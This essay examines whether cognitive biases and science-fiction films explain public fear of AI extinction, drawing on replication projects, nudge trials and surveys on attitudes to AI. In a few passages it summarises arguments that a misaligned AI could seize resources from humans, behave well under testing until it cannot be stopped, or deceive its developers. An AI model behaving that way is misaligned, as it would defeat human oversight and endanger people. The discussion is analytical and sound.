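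The usual objection to this kind of reasoning is that the probabilities are invented, so any expected death toll calculated from them is also a guess. If extinction means 8 billion deaths, the public's two median answers imply either 400 million expected deaths or about 533, depending on how the question is phrased.

A related objection concerns very small probabilities. Philosophers call one version *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens an unimaginably large harm if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can always threaten a harm large enough that handing over the wallet looks like the better bet. A decision rule under which you always hand it over seems flawed. But 1% isn't a tiny probability in this sense, and people insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that. The objection is much stronger against someone who says 1% only because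 it sounds like the smallest respectable number.

Small probabilities of enormous harm can also appear on both sides of a decision. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that keeping advanced AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence but would make people's misuse of power more dangerous. Anyone who counts the expected deaths from leaving AI unrestricted should also count the expected harm from restricting it.

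Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between two kinds of probability. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected the astronomers' ignorance, which further measurements resolved by showing that it would miss. A 10% chance of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects events that haven't been decided yet. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophe from *misaligned* AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user, in the same class as the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero. That is a good argument for research, but not for ignoring the danger until the research is finished.

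### A case for calm and a case for alarm

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for calm even though they expect AI to transform society, because they think the change will take decades, as it did with electricity. After a method is invented, companies still have to build products and people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption is slower still. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

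They apply the same reasoning to misaligned AI. A robot that broke traffic laws or stole because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly would fail long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. They admit they can't be certain, and they give no probability of catastrophe. They also worry about job losses, surveillance and inequality, so someone who agreed with them could be calm about extinction and still tell a pollster that AI is a serious concern.

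The case for alarm starts with a different view of advanced AI. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, traces their argument to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good reasoned that a machine better than any engineer at designing machines could design an even better one, and that repeating this process could produce a machine far more intelligent than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people may fail to give such a machine exactly the goals they intend. Since power and resources help with almost any goal, a machine with the wrong goal might take what humans need to survive.

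People can dispute each step of the argument without accusing anyone of bias. El Louadi objected in November 2025 that no AI had shown sustained, independent self-improvement and that progress had followed smooth trends. Defenders of the argument reply that such self-improvement might begin only after AI reaches some threshold, in which case smooth progress before then would be weak evidence of safety.

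Much of the disagreement is about whether a system's behaviour in low-stakes tests predicts its behaviour once it has power. Those who are alarmed think a sufficiently capable system could behave well until people could no longer stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. Someone could reach either conclusion by thinking about how reliable such tests are, without being influenced by films like *The Terminator* or assuming that the future will resemble the present.

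## When does a laboratory effect explain what a population believes?

Anyone who blames a bias for the public's view of AI is making a causal claim about millions of people, usually on the strength of experiments with a few hundred. For the claim to hold, the effect seen in those experiments has to meet four conditions:

1. *The effect is robust.* Other researchers find it when they repeat the experiment. An effect that was only a fluke in the original data can't explain anything.
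2. *It occurs in judgments about AI.* People who misjudge dice or the height of a mountain may not make the same mistake about a technology that they have used, read about and argued over.
3. *It pushes in the claimed direction.* Since availability can make AI seem either more or less dangerous, someone who blames it for public alarm has to show that frightening examples dominate.
4. *It is large enough to account for the attitude.* A bias that moves opinion by one percentage point doesn't explain why 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival.

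These are minimum requirements. An effect could meet all four while people also had good reasons for their view, in which case removing the bias might change few minds.

Most bias diagnoses of views on AI address only the first condition. In *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, for example, Critch argues that his chosen biases are robust by citing reviews of earlier research, including one of 53 experiments on the illusion of control and one of 208 on the mere-exposure effect. He cites no experiment in which people judged AI, and he doesn't estimate how far any of the biases would shift a developer's assessment. That is reasonable in a research agenda, which needs only a plausible hypothesis to justify further work, but it doesn't establish what causes anyone's attitude.

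### Which effects hold up

Psychologists often measure an effect with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of the higher group score above the lower group's average when d is 0.2, and about 73% do when d is 0.6.

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the experiments behind 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people across 36 samples, using the same computerised procedure in every sample. Ten effects replicated consistently, one replicated weakly and two did not replicate. The table gives the results most relevant to diagnosing bias.

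| What the experiment tested | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: seeing a number that is far too high or too low before making an estimate | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Question wording: whether to "allow" or "forbid" speeches against democracy | 0.65 | 1.96 |
| Gambler's fallacy: assuming that a man who has just rolled three sixes had been rolling for a long time | 0.69 | 0.61 |
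| Framing: describing the same disease programme by lives saved or by deaths | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Sunk cost: going to a football match in freezing weather because one paid for the ticket | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Flag priming: becoming more conservative after seeing photographs that include an American flag | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Currency priming: endorsing the social system more after seeing a faint picture of $100 bills | 0.80 | −0.02 |

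The anchoring effect may only appear larger in the repeated experiments because they were designed differently from the originals. But anchoring, framing and question wording are all clearly robust effects. Both failures were in experiments meant to show that merely seeing a symbol changes people's political attitudes.

A second project, *Many labs 2* by Klein, Vianello and colleagues, included a similar failure. It tested 28 effects on 15,305 people, about half of whom took part in each experiment. In one experiment, people unscrambled sentences containing heat-related words and then answered questions about global warming. The original researchers had found that the heat words increased belief in global warming, but the replication found no effect (d = −0.03). This is probably the closest either project came to testing a public worry about a large-scale danger.

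These results should make us cautious about the idea that images of killer robots make people afraid of AI simply by being familiar. They don't refute it, because a two-hour film about why machines might turn on people is a much stronger influence than a flag in the corner of a photograph.

In the second project, 15 of the 28 effects replicated, and the median d fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15. The effects that replicated included *false consensus*, the tendency to think that other people would choose as we do (d = 1.18 in one scenario and 0.95 in another), and the *less-is-better effect*, in which people rate a cheaper gift as more generous because it is expensive for its kind (0.78). The failures included an experiment on how emotion changes the weight people give to probabilities (−0.08) and one in which numbers that happened to be in view barely influenced people's estimates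 (0.04). The huge anchoring effects in the first project are therefore not good evidence that any number in a headline will influence readers' estimates, because the anchor in that project was part of the question.

Both projects used short, browser-based experiments, so their success rates may not apply to psychology as a whole. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) began with a random selection of papers from 54 journals, although practical constraints affected which replications went ahead. Of the 164 papers retested, 49.3% replicated by the usual standard of a statistically significant result in the original direction. By 12 other standards, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The median correlation between the variables under study fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the variation they shared (the correlation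 squared) fell from about 6% to 1%. Some of the decline was to be expected, because the researchers retested only positive findings, which by chance include more overestimates than underestimates.

Classic findings on judgment may replicate somewhat better than average. Feldman (2019), in *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making*, counted 23 successful replications, 3 partly successful, 6 inconclusive and 7 probably unsuccessful, a success rate of 59%, or 70% without the inconclusive ones. These figures come from a conference poster about one replication effort, so they are only a rough guide.

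A commentator who picks a bias from a long catalogue therefore has perhaps an even chance of picking one that replicates, but can improve those odds by consulting experts, who can often tell which findings are unlikely to replicate. In the second Many Labs project, researchers bet on the results in advance, and Klein and colleagues report a correlation of 0.755 between the market prices and replication success. So Critch was right to choose his biases by their reputation.

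### Students, stakes and puzzles

The Many Labs results partly answer the common objection that psychologists study students, who may not resemble everyone else. In the first project, results differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between participants in the United States and those in other countries. Klein and colleagues concluded that knowing which effect was being tested helped much more in predicting its size than knowing who the participants were. In the second project, only three of the 28 effects differed significantly between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and other societies.

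But the average participant in the second project was 22 or 23 years old, and nearly two-thirds were women. Students in Brazil and Ohio may have more in common with each other than with pensioners in their own countries. The participants' age matters here because, in Pew's surveys, concern about AI has changed differently over time among younger and older Americans.

Another objection is that people are careless in experiments because nothing depends on their answers. The evidence for this is mixed. Mild incentives reduced the error rate on the Linda problem, but Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, found that even very large rewards did little to improve other judgments. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi tasks that test for four kinds of error:

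- anchoring
- *base-rate neglect*, ignoring how common something is in general when judging a particular case
- failure to think through what would follow if some hypothetical event happened
- relying on a first intuition that is wrong

When the researchers raised the stakes a hundredfold, to more than a month's income, students took 40% longer to respond, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. The largest improvements came from relying less on intuition, and no task was close to free of bias.

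This experiment is good evidence for people who cite biases. A poll respondent earns nothing for being right about AI and has even less reason to think hard than a student in Nairobi, so we shouldn't expect people to answer carefully just because extinction is serious. The experiment didn't test what happens when people have months to think, look things up and argue with their friends, as some of the public have done about AI.

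The tasks are a more serious problem. Experimenters usually choose questions with a known answer, because otherwise they couldn't identify an error. They also tend to choose questions that people know little about, such as how many babies are born in the United States each day. Someone with no idea of the answer will understandably use whatever number is on the screen. Anchoring varied between samples in the first Many Labs project, and Klein and colleagues suggest that this was because some participants knew more about the height of Mount Everest or the population of Chicago.

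Few people have a settled estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and the huge effect of phrasing on their answers resembles the effect seen in anchoring experiments. Whether AI worries them is an easier question, because they can draw on their own experience, their values and what they have heard from people they trust. An experiment on guessing numbers is therefore a better guide to people's estimates of extinction risk than to whether they worry about AI.

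### Nudges in journals and in government

Even when an effect is real, published studies may exaggerate its size. The best evidence is from trials of *nudges*, small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that aim to change behaviour without banning anything or offering much money. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials from academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two American teams that test nudges for government agencies. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points (33.4%) in the journal trials and by 1.4 points (8.0%) in the government trials.

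The effect at scale was about a sixth of the published one. Much of the gap arose because journals publish only some of the trials that academics run. In DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper, the median number of people who received each nudge was 484 in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government ones. The typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points. If the true effect was 1.4 points, most such trials would find nothing significant, and those that did would, by chance, have overestimated the effect several times over. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial without a significant result had only about a 10% chance of being written up and published. Correcting for this reduces the academic average to 3.2 points.

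The final version of the paper attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often met people face to face, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

Both sets of trials tested attempts to change behaviour, so the sixfold gap doesn't measure how much a judgment bias shrinks outside the laboratory. But DellaVigna and Linos took their academic trials from two existing reviews, so the comparison does show that pooling many published studies doesn't always remove the exaggeration. The reviews of 53 and 208 experiments that Critch cites may also exaggerate the effects they report.

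Published results can also easily mislead people who know them. DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the average effect in the government trials, and the median answer was 4 points, almost three times the true figure. People who ran nudges professionally were much closer, with a median of 1.95 points.

### Why an average effect doesn't explain individuals

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to watch a film about dangerous AI or one about gardening, and the first group ends up 0.2 standard deviations more concerned about AI. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in age, politics, knowledge and everything else, apart from chance differences, so we can attribute the extra concern to the film. But it also means the comparison leaves out most of the things that make one person more worried than another.

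If we pick one person at random from those who saw the AI film and one from those who didn't, the chance that the person who saw it is more concerned is about 56%, only slightly better than chance. If 40% of a population has seen the film, having seen it accounts for about 1% of the variation in concern. The other 99% is variation within each group.

We also can't tell from the average whom the film affected. Everyone who watched it might have become slightly more worried, or a fifth of them might have become a full standard deviation more worried while the rest didn't change. Even if the average is zero, the film could have frightened some viewers and reassured others.

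Explaining a change over time requires different evidence. If 40% of the public had seen the film in both 2021 and 2026, and it was equally persuasive in both years, it would explain none of the increase in concern between them. For the film to explain the increase, more people must have seen it by 2026, or it must have become more persuasive, perhaps because real AI had started to look more like the AI in the story. If so, the progress of AI would also be part of the explanation.

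### When errors cancel and when they add up

The average of a population's estimates can be more accurate than most of the individual estimates. Suppose 1,000 people estimate a probability, and each is typically off by about 20 percentage points, with random errors that are unrelated to one another. Some people guess too high and others too low, so the average is typically off by 20 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.6 points. If a laboratory bias makes individual estimates erratic without pushing them all in the same direction, it will have almost no effect on average opinion.

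Errors with a common cause don't cancel out when we average people's estimates. If everyone's estimate is 5 points too high, the average will be too, however many people we ask. Partly shared errors also limit how accurate the average can be. Suppose 1,000 people, each with a typical error of 20 points, get their news from overlapping sources, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.1. The typical error of the average is then 20 × √(0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 1,000), or about 6.4 points. That is ten times what it would be if their errors were independent, and surveying a million people would hardly reduce it.

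Availability bias could distort the opinion of a whole country if people see the same films and headlines. If they see different ones, its effects could largely cancel out.

Random errors also don't always cancel when pollsters count the people above some threshold. Suppose that 10% of the public would be very concerned about AI after careful thought, and that people's answers also contain random errors that vary as much as their considered views do. If both follow a bell curve, about 18% will say they are very concerned. Many more people are just below the threshold than just above it, so the errors push more people over it than they pull back, even though the average level of concern stays the same. Estimates of very small probabilities have a similar problem, because someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% can easily overstate it by 10 points but can't understate it by more than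 1 point.

### How much could one film do?

The same arithmetic lets us estimate how much a typical laboratory effect could change a national poll. Suppose concern about AI follows a bell curve, pollsters count everyone in the upper half as "concerned", and a film then makes the 40% of the public who saw it 0.2 standard deviations more worried. Viewers who had been just below the threshold now cross it, so the share of viewers who are concerned rises from 50% to about 58%. The other 60% of the public stays at 50%. The national figure becomes

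0.4 × 57.9% + 0.6 × 50% = 53.2%,

an increase of about 3 points. A pollster might not even notice, since Gallup's margin of error in July was 4 points.

Concern in Pew's surveys actually rose much more, from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. For a film seen by 40% of the public to cause that 15-point rise alone, the share of its viewers who are concerned would have to rise from 37% to about 75%. That would take a shift of about one standard deviation, five times the effect in the example. If everyone had seen the film, a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations would be enough.

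The example generously assumes that the effect lasts until the poll, that the film was new, and that viewers and non-viewers started out equally concerned. It also ignores that viewers may alarm their friends, which would make the total effect larger. If the threshold were set so that only 10% of the public began above it, the share among viewers would rise to 14% and the national share by only 1.6 points. The number of viewers above the threshold would still grow by two-fifths, so a small shift in average opinion could add noticeably to the number of people with strong views.

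### The case for taking laboratory effects seriously

A defender of bias diagnoses can reply that people encounter far more than one film in real life. Five films that each shifted the same 40% of the public by 0.2 standard deviations would together shift them by one standard deviation, enough to produce the whole rise in Pew's figures. Headlines, jokes and conversations could add more. The reply is fair, but it assumes that the effects add up fully and don't fade, and that reassuring messages don't offset them.

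A bias can be very important without explaining any differences between people. If everyone underestimated the danger of AI by half because they assumed that life would go on as usual, the bias would cause all of the error in a survey's average without causing any of the variation between answers, so comparing worried people with calm people would never reveal it. This makes the bias harder to establish, because researchers can detect an error that everybody shares only by comparing people's answers with an independent standard, and nobody has one for AI catastrophe.

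Defenders can also point to effects that did carry over from research to ordinary life, such as the effect of question wording. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans opposed allowing speeches against democracy, but only 46% favoured forbidding them. More than 70 years later, the same change of wording had one of the largest effects in the first Many Labs project, in laboratories and online. A similar change would probably alter the results of a poll on whether to allow or forbid some kind of AI, although we would learn more from that about the poll than about what the public fears.

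Nudges are another example. The average effect in the government trials was small but clearly different from zero. A letter that raises a response rate by 1.4 percentage points produces 14,000 extra responses per million recipients, at almost no extra cost. DellaVigna and Linos think 1.4 points probably understates what behavioural science can do. Agencies can adopt the best version from each trial rather than the average one. The government teams also could rarely change defaults, the options people get if they do nothing, and changing a default tends to have a larger effect than sending a reminder.

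So laboratory research can identify influences that matter outside the laboratory. The nudge evidence was convincing because the government teams then tested the nudges on the people and decisions they cared about, with samples large enough to measure a small effect, and recorded every result. For AI, the equivalent would be to show a film to a random half of a large sample of the public and ask both halves about AI some weeks later.

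## Does science fiction make people afraid of AI?

Many people think of a film when they think of AI, and critics of AI alarm suggest that films make stories of AI disaster feel credible. Most researchers who have tested whether science fiction turns the public against AI have found no overall effect. But they have usually measured support for AI rather than fear of it, and they collected most of their data before ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

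### How a film could influence a judgment

The usual explanation is availability. Someone watches a film in which machines turn on people, and years later, when a pollster asks about AI, the film comes to mind easily. The person takes that ease as a sign that such a disaster is likely, and gives a more worried answer. The explanation fails if the person remembers the film but ignores it because it is fiction.

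"Comes to mind easily" can mean that people can recall an example with little effort, recall many examples, or easily imagine something that has never happened. Each can affect judgment differently.

Tversky and Kahneman's letter task doesn't separate the effort of recalling words from the number of words recalled. Besides R, they asked about K, L, N and V, which are also more common in third place. Of 152 people, 105 thought that most of the five letters were more common in first place. Words that start with K take less effort to recall than words with K in third place, but people can also recall more of them. These five letters are also unusual, since most English consonants are more common in first place. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?*, tested a wider range of letters on German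 speakers. People's estimates roughly followed the true frequencies, and neither effort nor number explained them well.

In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) separated how easily people recall examples from how many they recall. They asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, and then to rate how assertive they were. Those asked for twelve, which is harder, rated themselves as less assertive, even though they had recalled twice as many examples. By the same logic, someone who easily remembers *The Terminator* might become more worried about AI than someone who struggles to list ten films about killer robots.

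When people judge real risks, however, the number of cases they know of seems to matter more. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, asked people which of two dangers killed more people each year. The number of cases people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their answers better than how easily the name of the danger came to mind. In *How Do People Judge Risks* (2012), Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann again found that cases in people's own circles best predicted their judgments, while cases from the media hardly mattered. These results make it harder to blame films for fear of AI, because people know of killings by a rogue superintelligence only from fiction, not from their own circles.

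Science fiction would therefore have to work mainly through imagination. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. They told students about an invented illness and asked some of them to imagine having it. Those who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague or unfamiliar symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

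Imagining a problem can also change what people think the government should do about it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments in which AI helped people imagine how a distant policy problem might affect them personally. Compared with two control texts, this shifted attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 and 0.67 standard deviations. Attitudes to science funding shifted by only 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 shift was not statistically significant. The effect may have been smaller because people already had firmer opinions about science funding. If so, films could have a large influence on someone who has never thought about AI, though a film like *The Terminator* is not tailored to each viewer as the AI's help was.

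Some forms of availability are therefore robust enough to be worth testing on AI, which meets the first of the four conditions. Meeting the other three requires studies of people's views on AI after they watch science fiction.

### Are science-fiction viewers more opposed to AI?

The best survey evidence comes from Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 1,936 American adults from a probability panel in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again that autumn. In March, they asked respondents what first came to mind about AI. Nearly half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers", and 11% mentioned science fiction. *The Terminator* or its murderous computer system, Skynet, was the most common example, but only 35 people named either. Another 13% gave a *Pandora's box* answer, in which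 a technology gets out of control or leads to disaster. These answers covered job losses and surveillance as well as the end of the world, which 56 people mentioned.

People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, but they were not significantly more likely to give a Pandora's box answer. People who mentioned science fiction also did not support AI significantly less than others after Brewer and colleagues adjusted for age, politics, education and many other factors. So a film can be the first thing that comes to mind without determining what someone thinks of the technology. However, the survey offered only one small text box, and a person who typed "Terminator" may well have meant that AI would destroy us.

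The second survey measured how attitudes had changed. Support for AI was scored from 0 to 4 by averaging three answers, about developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI. How often people watched science fiction did not, on its own, predict a change in support. Given the margin of error, people who watched nearly every day could have lost at most about 0.12 points of support compared with those who rarely watched. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, or half the shift in the earlier example of a film seen by 40% of the public.

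This doesn't rule out a larger effect at an earlier age. Someone who saw *The Terminator* at 15 and has distrusted machines ever since would show no change between March and September 2020. But if many viewers were like this, frequent viewers should have been less supportive in the first survey, and they weren't.

Brewer and colleagues did find that watching science fiction was associated with changes in support among some groups. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted a score of 2.89 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for those who didn't watch it. Among people who never followed such news, the predicted scores were almost the same (2.40 and 2.33). News about AI was mostly favourable at the time, so Brewer and colleagues suggest that this coverage made friendly machines in films more believable and menacing ones less so. People who enjoy both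 science fiction and technology news may also have been enthusiasts whose support was already growing.

Conversation had the opposite effect. Among science-fiction fans, those who regularly talked about new technology had a predicted score of 1.77, against 2.65 for those who never did. Talking made little difference for people who didn't watch science fiction. This is the panel's best evidence that films cause opposition to AI, and Brewer and colleagues plausibly suggest that frightening films give people more to talk about. However, they had not predicted the direction of the result. Adding all three pairings of science fiction, news and talk to the model explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support. The pairings also largely cancel out, so according to the model's coefficients, someone who watches science fiction, follows technology news and talks about technology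 nearly every day would be about as supportive as someone who rarely does any of them.

Without the statistical adjustments, science-fiction viewers appear more supportive of AI. The University of Delaware, where most of the researchers worked, reported in August 2020 that 67% of frequent viewers in the same survey wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch science fiction. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. But people choose what to watch, so these differences don't show that science fiction reassures them. Someone who likes gadgets may enjoy both *Star Trek* and the idea of AI. This probably explains why the link between viewing and support was no longer significant after Brewer and colleagues adjusted for people's other characteristics.

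*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) has the same problem. The researchers gave 287 people a list of films about robots and a questionnaire about their attitudes to real ones. The more of these films people had seen, the more positive their attitudes were (a correlation of 0.28, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation). People who had seen *Wall-E*, *Moon* or *Bicentennial Man*, which all have likeable robots, tended to have more positive attitudes, and no film with threatening robots was associated with more negative ones. But the researchers recruited nearly half of these people at a London event where ticket-holders dressed up and explored film sets before a screening of *Blade Runner*. They acknowledge that people who enjoy such films may already have been interested in technology.

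*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022), a nationwide survey of 1,222 people, found that beliefs about fictional AI tend to match beliefs about real AI. Causation could run in either direction. Watching *The Matrix* might persuade someone that AI is dangerous, or someone who already thinks so might find the film more realistic.

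### Experiments with labels, pictures and films

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-selection by randomly assigning what each person sees. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter did this for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting science fiction. Young and Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans, according to their summary for general readers on the political science website Good Authority. They varied whether the weapons were called "killer robots" and whether people answered questions about science-fiction films before or after giving their opinion.

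Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that calling the weapons "killer robots" made no difference. When people explained their opposition to the weapons in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or military reasons.

The people who had seen the most science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and their opposition was stronger still if the questions about films came first. Availability would predict this pattern, since a reminder should have the most influence on people with the most films to remember. But nobody assigned them to watch those films, and they were a small part of the sample, so the result needs repeating. It also fits with the finding that science-fiction fans are keen on AI in general, since people can want more AI without wanting it to decide whom to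 kill.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested pictures. Their experiment was part of the March 2020 survey already described, so it is not independent evidence about a different group of people. Before giving their opinions, respondents saw one of four sets of images at random:

- no image at all
- an Amazon Echo Dot and the logo of Apple's Siri
- two friendly-looking household robots
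- a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film

They also read either no argument, a sentence about AI's benefits, a sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", or both.

The pictures alone did not significantly change support for AI. The sentences had a small effect. Support differed by 0.17 standard deviations between people who read only about benefits and people who read only about dangers. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no argument.

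Some combinations of pictures and text mattered more. Support was lowest, at 2.22 out of 4, among people who saw the film villains and read the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the Echo Dot and Siri and read about the benefits. This gap of about half a point is between the two most extreme of 16 groups, and it includes the effect of the text as well as the pictures. Bingaman and colleagues describe the interaction between words and pictures as small. A defender of the science-fiction explanation could still reasonably say that films in real life make a warning more memorable when someone else provides the argument.

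In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed people a whole film rather than a logo and two stills, which are a weak substitute. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him, or a film about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what a robot carer might do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference lasted at least two weeks. They were not significantly more willing to use a robot carer.

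The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect of the film on students' willingness to use the robot, because the margin of error was about half a point in either direction. Appel and colleagues argue that the film increased willingness indirectly, since students with a clearer idea of the robot felt that it fitted their principles better, and those who felt this were more willing to use it. The film did give students a clearer idea of the robot, but the other two links are only correlations. The robot in the film is also kind, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about a dangerous machine might have had a different effect.

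Some experimental evidence suggests that frightening stories can make people more worried about AI. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an honours project led by Tabi Ward, who wrote short stories about harms such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition and AI-designed chemical weapons. Vivid stories with an identifiable victim raised concern. The most compelling story, about a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in the future rather than based on a news report. The stories were more like warnings than entertainment, but the project still shows that people don't have to believe a story has happened for it to worry them.

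Whether people treat a story as information may depend on how fantastic it is. Appel and colleagues describe research by David Rapp and others, who put factual claims into stories and later quizzed readers about the real world. Readers used what they had learned from fantasy stories in their answers, but less than what they had learned from realistic ones. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that people generalize from fictional evidence, but suggests they do so less when the fiction is obviously unlike real life.

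### What people can picture and what they expect

The availability explanation assumes that people who can easily picture a disaster will think it more likely. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students actually expected.

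Students described the bad futures vividly, with wars against robots, machine dictatorships and a humanity with nothing left to do. They often named a film and left the interviewer to fill in the rest. One said, "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were mostly vague or modest, such as better healthcare or a robot that does the washing-up. More than half the students said the negative future was easier to talk about, and some pointed out that a story about a world where everyone is happy wouldn't have much of a plot.

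Yet most of them didn't expect the bad futures to happen as films showed them. Only two called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. The most common view was that it exaggerates a real problem. Many thought the worst scenarios could happen only in 100 or 200 years, if at all, and they more often saw the dull but pleasant futures, such as robots that wash dishes, as achievable. If they had expected whatever was easiest to imagine, they should have found robot wars more likely than these pleasant futures.

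The interviews are a limited test. They asked separately about imagination and expectation, which invites people to distinguish between the two, and people may not do that when a pollster calls. Vicsek and Pinter also had no comparison group, so the students might have been even calmer without the films. And a sample of 60 young, educated city-dwellers can't represent Hungary, let alone other countries.

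People's own accounts of what influenced them don't settle the question either, because people may know that an image came from a film without knowing whether it changed their opinion. All but eight of the students said that science fiction had affected their thinking, and seven of those eight brought it up themselves during the interview. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." In a survey of 151 Indian students by Negi (2026), 67.5% named science-fiction films as a primary influence on how they saw AI, but their views of AI were mixed.

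The remark about *The Terminator* also points to a weakness in the surveys. If people pick up the plot from jokes and conversations, even those who never watch science fiction have been exposed to it, so comparing them with fans will underestimate science fiction's effect. Experiments have a similar problem, since one more picture of a Terminator adds little for someone who has already seen many.

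Science fiction could even make people calmer. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film, and a few of their students had become more positive about AI in reaction to what they saw as excessive gloom. Someone who says that the idea of AI escaping human control is "just Terminator" is treating its resemblance to a film as a reason to doubt the danger. So the third of the four conditions, the direction of the effect, can't be assumed even when the film is frightening.

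*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) makes a more confident claim about what films can do. It cites *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as having made its subject more prominent and mobilised the public. This differs from the influence described in the availability explanation, because a film can make people think about a danger more often, or persuade them to act on it, without changing how likely they believe it is. *The Day After* also dramatised weapons that already existed and that governments were openly threatening to use.

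### Before and after ChatGPT

The literature on science fiction and AI is small and old. Ma’rof (2024) reviewed research on how negative stereotypes in science fiction and fantasy influence attitudes to AI, and found only nine studies, published between 2011 and 2023. When Brewer, Bingaman and their colleagues ran their first survey in March 2020, only 27% of Americans said they had heard a lot about AI, while 59% had heard a little and 13% had heard nothing. Six years later, nearly three-quarters of Americans had used it.

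Experience with AI tools could weaken the influence of films by giving people something else to think of. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 students in 2021–22 and another 30 in 2024–25. The later students, many of whom had used ChatGPT or similar tools, relied less on science fiction and talked more about misinformation, job losses and unfair decisions. But some of them found the films more believable than before, because machines could already hold a conversation and the next step in the plot seemed less far-fetched. Since the groups were small and made up of different people, the comparison is only weak evidence of how public thinking may have changed.

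Old films such as *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) could have contributed to the recent rise in concern about AI by becoming more believable as real AI improved.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to watch a full-length film about dangerous AI and then measured how afraid they said they were. Researchers who run such an experiment should also ask participants how likely they think the film's events are. Watching *Robot & Frank* gave students a clearer picture of a robot carer that lasted at least two weeks, but it didn't detectably change whether they wanted one. A frightening film might similarly give people a lasting picture of a catastrophe without making them expect it.

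## Is dread of AI a mistake?

In the 1970s, many Americans thought nuclear power was riskier than cars, although cars killed far more people. Psychologists who studied such judgments concluded that people respond to features of a hazard other than its death toll. They called one group of these features *dread*. A *dread risk* is a hazard that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about would fit this description. Psychologists and legal scholars still disagree about whether it is a mistake to respond to these features.

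### How psychologists measured dread

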